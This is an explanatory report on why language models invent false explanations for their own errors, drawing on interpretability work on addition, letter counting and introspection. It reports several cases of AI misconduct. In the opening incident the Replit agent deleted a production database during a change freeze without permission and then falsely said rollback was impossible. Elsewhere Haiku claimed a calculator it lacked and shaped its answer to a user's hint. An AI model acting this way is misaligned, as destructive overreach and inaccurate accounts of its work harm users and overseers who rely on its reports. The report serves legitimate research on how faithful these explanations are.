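# When language models invent explanations for failures caused by their own architecture

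## Why a model's account of its own error can be false

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes what is likely to come next. Companies build chatbots on such models, and also agents, which run commands as well as write. People who catch one of these systems in a mistake tend to ask it why, and they nearly always get a reason, which researchers call a self-explanation. Self-explanations are usually fluent, but they often do not give the actual cause.

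In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent from the company Replit. The agent deleted a live database during a freeze on all changes. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had run commands without permission and had panicked at empty query results. It also told him that a rollback (the function that returns a project to an earlier state) was impossible because every version of the database was gone. But The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that the rollback worked. The Stack (2025) pointed out that Replit's own quick-start guide lists database changes among the things a rollback reverses.

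The following month the social network X briefly suspended the account of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, and users asked Grok why. Gizmodo (2025) collected three answers. One gave inappropriate posts as the reason, another gave a statement that Israel and the United States were committing genocide in Gaza, and the third denied that any suspension had happened. BOOM found a French reply that cited statistics on homicide rates by race and a Portuguese one that suggested bugs or mass reports. Musk called the suspension "just a dumb error" and said that Grok "doesn't actually know why it was suspended", according to RTHK's *AI chatbot Grok left smarting by Gaza 'genocide' row* (2025). The denial was plainly false, but the other answers can't be checked because X gave no official explanation.

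Most of these false statements have ordinary causes. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, wrote in a post carried by LatestLY (2025) that the agent had lacked the proper internal documentation. Grok's suspension happened outside the model. The word "panicked" is different because it purports to describe what was happening inside the system while it made the mistake. Checking such a claim requires some knowledge of what happens inside.

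### How a model produces an answer

Before a model receives text, a fixed procedure called tokenization cuts it into tokens, chunks that are often only part of a word, and replaces each with a number. A common word may be one token and a rare one four or five. The model doesn't receive the letters, so it has to have learned how its tokens are spelled. Tokenization is usually suspected as the cause when a model miscounts the r's in "strawberry".

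A language model runs its network once for each token it writes, and each run is called a forward pass. Each token in the text becomes a long list of numbers, called activations, which the network transforms layer by layer until the last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. The software then picks one, with a setting called temperature controlling how much chance is involved, and adds it to the text. When a model answers 36+59 without writing out any steps, the calculation takes place in the activations and none of it appears in the text.

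The context window is the limited stretch of text a model can take into account at one time. It holds the user's messages, the model's earlier replies, and any files or command outputs the application has added. The model produces each token using only this text and its weights, the numbers set during training.

Many models also write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Its tokens go into the context window, where later forward passes can use them, much as a person uses scratch paper. This makes some of the model's computation visible, though not necessarily the part that decided the answer.

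A structural error is caused by how a model is built or run, such as by its tokenization, its context window, or the way it computes sums. Other errors come from missing knowledge. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, asked for a birthday and told to answer only if it knew, gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The model lacked the fact and guessed. A model that miscounts the letters in a word, however, may well be able to spell that word correctly. In that case it has the knowledge it needs, and the error comes from how it uses that knowledge to produce a count.

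*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) similarly distinguishes responses that stay wrong whatever one changes at run time from errors made even though the model contains the relevant information. It uses "confabulation" only for the first kind, errors of missing knowledge. In this report, by contrast, a confabulated explanation is a false account of a cause, given without intent to deceive and without access to the real cause. A lie differs because the truth is available to the speaker, who withholds it in order to mislead. Lemkin told Fortune afterwards that all AIs "lie" (the quotation marks were Lemkin's own), but an agent without the documentation had no truth to withhold, at least about the rollback. A transcript would not have settled this without Masad's information about which documents the agent could access.

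### Where an explanation can come from

When someone asks a model why it made an error, the reply may be a readout, meaning that it depends on the internal process it describes. It may also be an inference from the visible conversation, aided by general knowledge, or text that merely fits the question.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) provides the best evidence that readouts exist. Lindsey recorded a model's activations on a prompt written in capitals and subtracted the activations on a control prompt, which left a numerical pattern for "all caps". Lindsey then added this pattern to the activations of Claude Opus 4.1 while a prompt asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. The model reported a thought related to loudness or shouting before it had written anything that could have revealed the injection to it. With the best choice of layer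 and strength, Opus 4.1 and its predecessor Opus 4 succeeded about 20% of the time.

Lindsey requires a model's report about itself to be both accurate and grounded, meaning that a different internal state would have produced a different report. The state must also influence the report inside the network, not through text the model has already written. A further condition, which the experiments do not test directly, is that the model represent the state as its own. If a model says it is a transformer, the network design behind most current language models, its report is accurate but ungrounded, because it would write the same thing whatever its activations were.

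The evidence suggests that models are unreliable at reporting on their own earlier computation, but not incapable of it. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024) argues that an explanation cannot reflect the execution that produced the answer, because it is simply another execution of the model with no access to the first. This seems too strong, since later forward passes in a transformer draw on stored activations from earlier positions as well as on the tokens. Lindsey also found that these activations can affect self-reports. When the experimenter put the out-of-place word "bread" into a model's reply, the model disowned it in the next turn as an accident. When the experimenter also planted the pattern for "bread" in the activations that preceded the word, the model accepted it as intended. Lindsey's experiment did not test explanations of errors, and Lindsey stresses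 that failures of introspection remain the norm.

A model can also infer facts about itself from its own output, and this can work quite well. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 whether its temperature was high or low. At a low setting, the model answered "relatively low" because, it said, its recent replies had been consistent and not especially creative. Comșa and Shanahan count this as a minimal form of introspection, because the temperature did shape the text the model reasoned from. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) objects that any third party could have reached the same conclusion from the same text by the same method. On this view, the model lacks privileged access, which is information about itself that an outside observer with the same text does not have.

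For someone investigating a structural error, this objection matters most, because people have published a great deal about why language models fail. A model can correctly explain why it miscounted letters from that literature alone. Such an explanation may be true and useful, but the model would have given the same one if this error had had another cause.

A model can explain itself with text that merely fits the question. When Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini 1.5 Pro for a short poem about elephants and a description of its creative process, it said it had "read the poem aloud several times", which the model could not do. In a purer case, from AI Weirdness' *ChatGPT will apologize for anything*, ChatGPT apologized in a new conversation for advice it had never given about hiring a giraffe.

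All of these accounts can read exactly alike, because the model generates them all one likely token at a time and has learned from many human explanations. A single reply can also mix them. In the all-caps experiment, the model called the injected thought "overly intense". Lindsey could confirm that the model had detected the thought and identified its topic, but could not confirm that description, which may be an embellishment.

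*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato et al., 2026) distinguishes between plausibility and faithfulness, which readers easily confuse. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people or resembles human reasoning, and faithful if it reflects the process that produced the output. Developers tune models to give coherent and helpful replies, which favours plausibility, and a reader who has only the reply can judge only whether the explanation is plausible.

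*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) describes an experiment in which a language model tuned a compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions, and gave a reason for each change. The changes helped 72% of the time, but the stated reasons matched the measurements only 41% of the time. On one benchmark, the model attributed a small speedup to fewer cache misses (failed look-ups in the processor's fast memory), although the miss rate stayed between 22.17% and 22.18%. In a companion task, the model tuned a neural network's training and could see the relevant quantities directly, and 90% of its reasons matched. The reasons concerned hardware and training runs, not the model's own workings, and two tasks that differ in many respects are weak evidence for a general rule. Still, one would expect this result if the explanations were inferences,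 which would be more accurate when the text contained the evidence.

### The human precedent

Psychologists found this problem in people before language models existed. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe asking 52 passersby to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, yet nobody gave position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied its influence when interviewers raised it. In another study, 81 students memorized word pairs and later answered questions such as one asking them to name a detergent. Memorizing related pairs, such as "ocean-moon" for "Tide", doubled the rate of target answers from 10% to 20% on average. The students explained that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

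In an experiment that Nisbett ran with Nancy Bellows, subjects read a job applicant's file and then reported how details such as good looks or a spilled cup of coffee had influenced their judgments of the applicant. Observers who never saw the file guessed what the influence would be. For judgments of intelligence, the subjects' reports correlated .94 with the true effects, but the observers' guesses correlated .98. For judgments of how likable, sympathetic and flexible the applicant seemed, both groups were equally inaccurate. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their judgments using shared theories about what usually causes what, and that a report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess.

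Nisbett and Wilson's work has had critics, and they conceded some points themselves, including that the shoppers in their study may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the causes of a decision are distinct from the process of deciding, so a person can be wrong about the causes and still introspect well on the process. This objection matters less for structural errors, because the investigator is looking for their causes.

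"Confabulation" was originally a clinical term. Patients with certain brain lesions give coherent, confident and false reasons for what they have done, and, as Chacón Sartori notes, they are not lying, because they believe what they say. The comparison with models is imperfect. An explanation from a model can be shown to be false without settling whether the model believes it. The shoppers were also applying theories about people to themselves, whereas many of a model's explanations come from human life, which is presumably why a coding agent reported that it had panicked. And a shopper makes a choice only once, but an experimenter can run a model from exactly the same starting text a thousand times, change one thing, and examine its internal workings as it runs.

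### Interventions

Intervening means changing one suspected cause, holding the rest fixed and rerunning the model to see whether the output changes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a case similar to the stockings example. Researchers gave models a prompt with worked multiple-choice examples in which the correct answer always came first, and the models became more likely to choose the first option. To test whether position caused a particular wrong answer, researchers can shuffle the options in the examples, keep the questions the same and run the model again. If the wrong answer goes away, position was a cause, whatever explanation the model gave. In related experiments with hints planted in the prompt, models used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their chains of thought.

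Because chance enters the choice of tokens, one rerun proves little. The quantity to estimate is a difference between two error rates,

effect = P(error | suspected cause present) − P(error | suspected cause removed),

with everything else the same. If a model errs in 80 of 100 runs and, after the change, in 15 of 100, the effect is 0.65. A second comparison has to go with it. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that models can react to trivial alterations, even a missing comma, so the investigator also needs a control edit of similar size that leaves the suspected cause in place. If the control edit removes the error too, the result says little about the suspected cause. A null result has its own trap, since a model may reach the same output by another path when one path is closed. Herrewijnen and colleagues mention models that go on predicting the sentiment of a text after every word expressing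 sentiment has gone.

An edit to the text usually changes several things at once. Researchers with access to the network can make more exact changes by altering the activations directly. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) does this while keeping the visible text fixed, so the model cannot detect the change from the wording. Researchers use similar methods to identify a circuit, a set of internal components shown by experiment to carry out a particular computation.

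An explanation of an error is faithful if it names the cause that interventions found to have produced the error. The investigator finds this cause before asking the model anything, because a fluent answer heard early is likely to become the investigator's own hypothesis. The investigator then asks the model for an explanation and scores it against the measured cause. A correct answer may still come from general knowledge, so its source needs a further test, modeled on Nisbett and Wilson's use of observers. Training comes last because it uses the measured causes as labels, and without them a developer can only reward explanations for sounding right.

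## Arithmetic: what the model computes and what it says it did

Arithmetic is convenient for comparing a model's explanation of its answer with the measured cause. Every sum has one right answer, and researchers have traced in some detail how several networks add.

### Adding 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a substitute network that approximates the original but has more interpretable parts, called features, which often respond to one recognizable thing. For a given prompt, they could graph how the features affected each other and the answer. Because the graph describes the substitute, they treat it as a hypothesis about Haiku, which they can test by suppressing or swapping features in Haiku itself.

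For 36+59, the graph splits into two parallel paths. One estimates the rough size of the sum. In it, a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 leads to a feature for sums near 92. The other path finds only the last digit and works like a memorized table. A feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together the paths give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5, and neither path carries a 1.

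The researchers then asked Haiku for the sum in one word and, after it answered 95, asked how it got that. Haiku replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. The researchers traced a new graph back from "95" in this conversation and found the same features as for the bare sum, so Haiku had not switched to the school method because a person was asking. Part of its account is close to the truth, since the network does look up the last digit of 6 plus 9, but the carrying doesn't match what the network did.

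Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learns the two abilities. It learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, which describe how people add. It learns to add as training adjusts its weights to produce the right answers, and nothing in that process requires its method to resemble the one people describe. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plainer account of the same work, says only that the mismatch "may reflect" this difference. That caution seems right because nobody tested the explanation, though it is plausible and fits the case. One test would be to train a model on text that leaves out the school method of addition and ask it the same question.

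The researchers estimate that their method gives a satisfying picture for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even then the graph captures a small fraction of what the model does. A step that appears in the graph is therefore better evidence than a step that is missing from it. The last-digit lookup is also supported by a test on a list of citations. Haiku had to supply the year for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the year is 1959 plus the volume number, and the feature for 6 and 9 was active. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

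This well-known example can't show how models explain their errors, because Haiku's answer of 95 is correct and only its account of how it got there is false. That account would also have been a good answer to a slightly different question, how to check that 36+59 is 95. Studying how models explain failures requires sums they get wrong and a measured reason for the errors.

### Where sums go wrong

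People add from the right, so each carry is ready when they reach the next column, but a language model writes its answer from the left. To get the first digit of 77778+22222 right, it must already have computed the carry from 8+2 in the last column and passed it through four columns that each sum to 9.

In *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) analyzed a single-layer network they had trained only to add five-digit numbers. For a middle digit of the answer, the network uses three attention heads, components that fetch information from earlier tokens. One head adds the two digits in the column, another checks whether the next column to the right produces a carry or sums to exactly 9, and the third checks for a carry one column further on. Because the network checks only those two columns for carries, it handles 45+55 but is unreliable on 445+555, where the carry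 has to pass through more columns. To confirm what the heads do, Quirke and Barez replaced each head's output with its average over many sums. On sums without carries, replacing the output of the head that adds the column raised the loss, the measure of error used in training, from 0.05 to 3.7, while replacing that of either other head raised it only to 0.08.

This network gets about 1% of sums wrong, including 77778+22222. In *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2025) found that the smallest design with accuracy above 99.999% had two layers with three heads each. Before it outputs any digits, the larger network sorts every column into one of three types: sums of 10 or more, which carry, sums of 8 or less, which don't, and sums of 9, which carry only if a carry comes in. It then works through the columns from the right and resolves the uncertain ones. All fifteen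 two-layer addition networks that they trained, for numbers of 5 to 15 digits, learned this procedure. This is a very clear example of a structural error, because the failure has a known place in the computation and nearly disappears when the network is large enough to perform the missing step. The extra layer may not account for all of the improvement, though, because Quirke and colleagues also added more rare sums to the training data.

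Networks trained only on sums may not be a good guide to a model that learned arithmetic incidentally from web text. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues studied ordinary language models, chiefly Llama 3 8B, in *Modular Arithmetic* (2025). Llama 3 8B has a single token for each three-digit number, so it has to produce all of "578" in one forward pass. They found separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds digits, and tested each group by overwriting its values with those from a different sum. For example, while the model worked on 347+231, which is 578, they gave the units neurons the values they had taken during 261+512, which is 773. The model then tended to answer 573, which is the original answer with its last digit replaced by that of the other sum. Over 200 pairs of sums, the answer changed in exactly the intended way 51% of the time for units, 33% for tens and 68.5% for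 hundreds. In the larger Llama 3 70B the rates were between 15% and 33.5%, so the separation between digits is real but far from complete.

The model seems to handle carries outside the neurons for each digit position. When Baeumel and colleagues transplanted units activity from a sum that carries, 347+415, into 347+231, the probability of 572, which has the new last digit but no carry, rose far more than that of 582, which has both. If carries are handled separately, a digit that is off by one, with its neighbours correct, suggests a carry error, whereas a digit that is off by four suggests a fault in the neurons for that position.

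Nikankin and colleagues, whose 2024 work Baeumel and colleagues summarize, describe arithmetic in language models as a "bag of heuristics": many neurons that each respond to a simple pattern, such as a result between 200 and 290 or a result that leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5. If so, there may be no step at which a given sum went wrong. The model outputs the answer that most of the active heuristics support, and it makes an error when too few of the right ones are active or when the wrong ones are. This description may be compatible with a digit-by-digit method. In a small, informal check, Baeumel and colleagues found a neuron for even results among the units neurons and one for results from 900 to 999 among the hundreds neurons, as one would expect if the heuristics were parts of such a method. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes a tidier mechanism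 in Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose addition module that represents numbers as positions on circles. Nobody has yet reconciled these accounts, and the mechanism may well differ between models.

The most detailed account of actual errors in a language model comes from Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*. They gave Qwen3-4B 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers, and found that its mistakes were mostly off by one. They propose that the model doesn't hold a carry as a whole number. It holds an estimate of a continuous quantity, which they call the carry potential:

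Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

Here r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on. The correct carry is Φ rounded down. In 123+392+136, the hundreds column receives 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51, so the carry is 1 and the hundreds digit is 5+1 = 6. If the model's estimate of Φ is slightly noisy, it will go wrong when Φ lies close to a whole number:

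P(error | Φ) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

In this formula, δ is the fractional part of Φ, σ is the size of the noise, and Q(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds x. Wen and colleagues fitted σ at about 0.05. A potential of 0.95 then gives an error about 16% of the time, and one of 1.51 almost never does. The curve fits the observed off-by-one errors fairly well (R² = 0.80). It also helps explain why long carries are difficult, because in 77778+22222 the potential reaching each of the upper columns is exactly 1, where an error is most likely.

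Only part of this evidence is causal. Wen and colleagues used probes, simple classifiers trained to read a quantity off the activations, to recover the column sum and the carry, then rebuilt each digit of the answer from the two, getting 86.7% of digits correct. Replacing the decoded column sum with the true one raised this to 90.5%, while replacing the decoded carry raised it to 96.0%, so errors in the decoded carry matter more. They also pushed the model's activations along the line from a lower carry to a higher one, and digits near a threshold flipped under smaller pushes than digits far from one. This intervention tests causation, but only in the last layer, where the digit is nearly determined, so it reveals little about how the noise got in. Probes can show that information is present but not that the model uses it. Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, could read the carries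 in three-digit sums almost perfectly by layer 19 of the 32 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but did not test whether later layers depend on them.

Someone without access to activations can still test for a carry error by comparing similar sums. Suppose a model gets 77778+22222 wrong. Changing one final digit to make 77778+22221 removes every carry. As a control, 77779+22222 also changes one final digit by 1 but keeps the whole chain of carries. If the error disappears in the first case and remains in the second, over enough runs and enough sums of this kind, the carry is a good candidate for the cause. A model that then says it dropped a carry has given a roughly faithful explanation. The wording alone doesn't show this, because Haiku said nearly the same thing about 36+59, where it was false.

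### Claimed calculations

Lindsey and colleagues give another example, closer to a failure, in which Haiku can't do the calculation. They compared an easy problem that needs the square root of 0.64 with a hard one that needs the cosine of 23423. On the easy problem, Haiku's written reasoning matched the graph, which showed it using the square root of 64. On the hard one, Haiku wrote that it had used a calculator. It had no calculator, so that statement is false regardless of what the model computed. The graph suggested that Haiku had guessed, with no sign of a real computation. The researchers add that they can't rule out computation their method doesn't detect. For instance, the model might favour digits that are common in cosines.

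In a variant of the problem, the user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Haiku's next step after finding the cosine was to multiply it by 5. The graph shows that Haiku divided the suggested 4 by 5 to get 0.8, then presented 0.8 as the cosine it had found. In this case, the researchers intervened by suppressing the features for "4", for "5" or for the division, and each made Haiku less likely to write 0.8. When they changed the suggested answer, Haiku's reasoning changed too and consistently reached the number the user had named. On the square root, Haiku kept reaching the correct result despite the hint.

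The hint case is stronger evidence than the calculator case. Haiku's claim about the calculator is plainly false, but the evidence for what it did instead is that something is missing from a graph the researchers know to be incomplete. In the hint case, they found a particular cause, removed it and saw the output change. This was a single, somewhat artificial prompt, and they already suspected what they would find when they analysed it, but experiments with hints on many more questions suggest the same conclusion.

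### Reciting a method and running it

If models learn to explain and to calculate separately, some should be able to explain a method well but not carry it out. Zhang (2025), in *Comprehension Without Competence*, argues that this is true of language models in general. The paper opens with a once-famous question, whether 9.9 is greater than 9.11. Claude Sonnet 4 said that 9.11 was larger, "since 90 is greater than 11 in the hundredths place", a reason that supports the opposite answer. GPT-4o made the same mistake and mentioned software version numbering, in which 9.11 does come after 9.9. Yet both models correctly described how to compare decimals in general, and Claude Sonnet 4 got the comparison right when it used these same two numbers as its worked example.

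Zhang attributes the mistake to the words that appear near "9.11" in the training text. LLaMA2-7B-chat continued the phrase "9.11 is a" with words such as "day" and "tragedy", and "9.9 is a" with "number" and "decimal". This shows an association in an older, smaller model, but doesn't establish what caused the error in Claude or GPT-4o. The research lab Transluce had gone further in 2024 with a Llama model that made this kind of mistake. It found that neurons linked to Bible verses and to the September 11 attacks were active during the comparison, and that switching off the Bible-verse neurons tended to correct the answer. In the Bible, verse 9:11 comes after 9:9. The comparison is mainly of historical interest now, but it remains a good example of a cause that few people would have guessed and that the model's own explanation didn't mention. GPT-4o's remark about software versions suggests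 a similar cause, but a person who had read about the mistake might say the same thing.

Zhang argues more broadly that models keep instructions and execution in separate places, with nothing connecting them. The evidence comes from 250 arithmetic problems, each written as an instruction, an equation and a worded result. In LLaMA2-7B-chat, the instructions formed a cluster well apart from the equations and worded results. But an explanatory sentence and a string like "56 × 76 = 4256" differ in almost every respect, so they would probably be far apart even in a model that constantly used its instructions. Zhang didn't test whether intervening on either cluster changed the other.

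Zhang also claims, based on a mistaken argument, that this kind of network cannot do exact arithmetic in a single forward pass. Zhang argues that a transformer of fixed depth can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, and that multiplication is outside this class because it needs carries passed along one after another. In fact, multiplying two whole numbers is in TC⁰, which is the class of problems that circuits of logic gates can solve when the number of gates in a row stays constant as the input grows, the total number of gates grows only polynomially, and the gates include ones that take a majority vote of their inputs.

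The reason is that carries don't have to wait for each other. When adding two numbers, a carry enters column i exactly when some column to its right produces one and every column in between passes it on:

cᵢ = OR over all j < i of (gⱼ AND pⱼ₊₁ AND … AND pᵢ₋₁)

In decimal terms, gⱼ means that column j sums to 10 or more, and pₖ means that column k sums to 9 or more. A circuit can check all these conditions at the same time, however long the numbers are. The certain and uncertain columns in Quirke and colleagues' two-layer networks are the same g and p. Multiplication amounts to adding many shifted copies of one number, which the majority gates can also do in constant depth. Zhang also argues that the network's feed-forward parts can't multiply exactly because they are piecewise linear. This is true over all real numbers but not over a finite set of inputs, where a piecewise linear function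 can take any values.

The failures therefore need to be explained by what training produced, though this doesn't mean that a particular model has learned to multiply, or that a network of fixed size could handle numbers of any length. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026), for example, probes of a small Llama model fine-tuned on arithmetic could read the last digit of each number being added, but the last digit of their sum was nearly absent. Even where the model's internal representation of numbers improved, accuracy still collapsed on numbers with more digits. Training had produced something that worked for the lengths it covered, not a rule that extends to longer numbers. The test is a little ambiguous, as the paper points out, since a model may fail on longer numbers because it represents them badly or because it can't apply the procedure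 to them.

How well models add depends heavily on whether they may write out the steps. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) had 13 open models of up to 32 billion parameters directly answer addition and subtraction problems with two or three numbers of two or three digits each. The median model got 87.4% right. When the same problems were written in English words, such as "forty-four plus twenty-two", the median fell to 36.4%, and in Italian words it fell to 6.8%. The components that mattered most for digits overlapped only slightly with those that mattered for words, and when a model barely used its digit components on a problem in words, it almost always failed. Accuracy also varies considerably between models. On additions of one to six digits, Yan measured 97.29% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and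 60.61% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

Writing out the steps makes the problem easier. For 23×17, a model can write 230, then 161, then 391, so each step takes only a short multiplication or a sum. Zhang cites a proof that a transformer of fixed depth can solve problems far beyond TC⁰ if it is given enough written steps. Zhang accepts that reasoning models do better for this reason, but calls it a workaround. The strongest current models normally reason in writing or run a program before they answer, and calculations of this size are routine for them. The percentages above are for smaller models answering without that help, and Haiku also had no such help when it added 36 and 59.

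Zhang is right that a model may recite a method it doesn't follow. Claude Sonnet 4 recited a method that was better than its answer, while Haiku's answer was fine but the method it recited wasn't its own. This mismatch doesn't follow from the architecture, so it has to be measured for each model and task.

### A wrong answer learned in training

Some arithmetic errors that seem to come from a model's architecture have other causes. Section 7.4 of the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic published with the model in 2026, describes a behaviour called "answer thrashing". On one problem the model worked out that the answer was 24 and then wrote 48. It corrected itself, wrote 48 again, and after several rounds of this wrote that a demon had possessed it.

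Training caused the error by rewarding the wrong answer. Neither tokenization nor carries contributed, since the model calculated correctly each time and a learned tendency to answer 48 overrode the result. Changing the problem's digits, the test that exposes a carry error, would probably make this error disappear too, so an investigator might mistake it for a carry error. A better test is to give the identical problem to a copy of the model saved before that part of training and see whether it writes 24.

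The demon explanation is obviously false, but it is right that something other than the calculation was determining the answer. The model could have inferred that from its own text, where 24 and 48 appeared side by side.

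## Letter counting: testing whether tokenization caused the error

In August 2024 people were sharing screenshots of chatbots saying that "strawberry" has two r's. Language Log's *AIs on Rs in "strawberry"* (2024), a linguistics blog post, collected several of these, along with the chatbots' replies when people objected. In an exchange from the magazine *Inc.*, a user spelled the word out in pieces and counted three r's. ChatGPT replied that the user had "cleverly split up the word" to make it look that way, and that there were "still just two". In another conversation it said that the r in "straw" doesn't change the overall count. Google's Gemini, by contrast, agreed as soon as a reader of the blog mentioned the third r, and said it "must have missed one".

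Of these replies, only Gemini's offers a cause. It implies that the model went through the letters and skipped one, but nothing suggests that it did. People who know something about language models usually blame tokenization instead. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote a list of questions about why language models can't spell, can't reverse a string and are bad at simple arithmetic, and answered each with the single word "Tokenization". *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) uses this list as a test passage. Models learn from text like this, so a model that miscounts letters today may well explain that it reads tokens, not letters. That is an accurate description of language models, but it may still be the wrong explanation of a particular error.

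### From letters to tokens

Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. Before model training, a program splits a large body of text into individual characters. It then repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring units into a new unit until the vocabulary reaches the desired size. The tokenizer later applies the same merges to any new text. Frequent strings become single tokens, and the boundaries needn't fall between syllables or meaningful parts of a word. According to a commenter on Language Log's December 2024 post *The "Letter Equity Task Force"*, OpenAI's tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry".

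The ID number for "berry" doesn't show that the token contains two r's. A model has to learn this in training, for instance from text that spells words out, and models do so to a considerable extent. *CHARBENCH* (Uzan and Pinter, 2026) cites earlier work in which researchers recovered correct spellings from models that had only received tokens. One of those studies attributes this to tokenizers splitting related strings differently, which gives the model several sources of evidence about the same letters.

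Once a model has learned what its tokens contain, counting a letter takes only a sum. Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, gives a short proof. If a string consists of tokens z₁ to zₙ, then for any letter a,

count of a in the string = (count of a in z₁) + (count of a in z₂) + … + (count of a in zₙ)

because every occurrence of the letter lies in exactly one token. For str/aw/berry this gives 1 + 0 + 2 = 3. The vocabulary is finite, so a network could in principle store the count of every letter in every token and add up the ones it needs, without ever representing the letters as separate positions. Boman is careful to claim only that such a computation is possible. Whether training produces it is an empirical matter, and Boman reports no experiments.

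The argument also doesn't extend to every question about spelling. Counts of double letters don't add up across tokens, because a split such as ber/ry would put one r in each token and neither would contain "rr". To find a letter's position, a model needs the lengths of all the earlier tokens as well as the letter's place within its own token. If tokenization causes errors, it would probably cause more of them on these questions than in plain letter counting.

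### What predicts the errors

Uzan and Pinter tested this on 175,000 strings of 4 to 10 characters, sampled from a web-text dataset. They asked seven models, the strongest of which was GPT-4o, four kinds of question about the strings: how often a letter occurs, how many different letters there are, and where a given letter first and last appears. They told the models to answer with only a number. The models did best at counting how often a letter occurs, as in the "strawberry" question, averaging 77.3%, and GPT-4o reached 89.5%. The models averaged 43.6% on finding a letter's first occurrence and 32.4% on finding its last.

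Uzan and Pinter then correlated correctness with various properties of each word. For letter counting, correctness barely correlated with the number of tokens in the word (−0.048 on average). It correlated much more strongly with the true count (−0.307), so models made more errors when the letter occurred more often. The gap was wider for GPT-4o, at 0.009 and −0.340. Llama-3.3-70B was an exception, because its errors tracked word length rather than the count.

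These figures count against the idea that models miscount a word because it splits into many pieces. But all seven models use byte-pair encoding, so the comparison can show whether one split is worse than another but can't show whether a model that received letters would do better than all of them. The correlation with the true count could mean that counting to three is harder than counting to one, but a model that answered "1" every time would produce the same pattern. Mistral-7B, the smallest model on the list, may have been doing something close to this. It scored 71.7% on letter counting and no more than 31% on anything else, and its correlation with the true count was the strongest, at −0.531.

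Tokenization does seem to matter for questions about a letter's position. For GPT-4o, the best predictor of an error was the length of the token containing the letter, with correlations of about −0.25. Long tokens apparently make it harder to locate a letter within a word. So "I read tokens, not letters" is a better explanation when a model misplaces a letter than when it miscounts one.

The older literature is less clear than either side tends to suggest. Uzan and Pinter list a 2024 study by Zhang, Cao and You among those that treat tokenization as crucial. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) cites the same study as showing that tokenization explains only a fraction of counting errors. Uzan and Pinter also list a study by Fu and colleagues among those that found tokenization insignificant, but Boman notes that it did find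 an association between errors and the number of tokens. The evidence is hard to interpret partly because many experiments put separators between letters to force the tokenizer to split them. As Uzan and Pinter point out, this also makes the input longer and less like the model's training data.

### Correct counts that don't reach the output

If a model's activations contain the right count when it writes the wrong one, missing information about letters can't be the whole explanation. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, looked for this in twelve versions of the Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They used 10,000 prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", balanced so that the answer was equally often 1, 2 or 3, and took the model's next token as its answer. The base models scored close to the 33% expected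 from guessing. The Qwen and Gemma models mostly answered "1" whatever the word, and the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly over the three numbers.

Datta and colleagues trained probes to read the letter count from the activations, and tested them on words and tokens they had not been trained on. At the last token of the word, the probes were right more than 80% of the time in most layers, including on words the model miscounted. For single tokens in Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy in the early layers was above 90%. The models had therefore learned roughly the table that Boman describes, and had also combined its entries across tokens. At the end of the prompt, where the model has to produce its answer, the probes' accuracy was consistently below 80%, so some of the information seems to be lost by that point.

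To see what happened after that, Datta and colleagues used the logit lens, which passes an intermediate layer's activations through the network's final output step as if that layer were the last. In the samples with wrong answers, the last layers raised the probability of the wrong number relative to the right one. The final layer alone raised the model's habitual answer by about 30% in Qwen2.5-3B and 7% in Llama-3.2-3B. The researchers call the parts responsible "negative circuits" and conclude that the models compute the correct answer and then suppress it.

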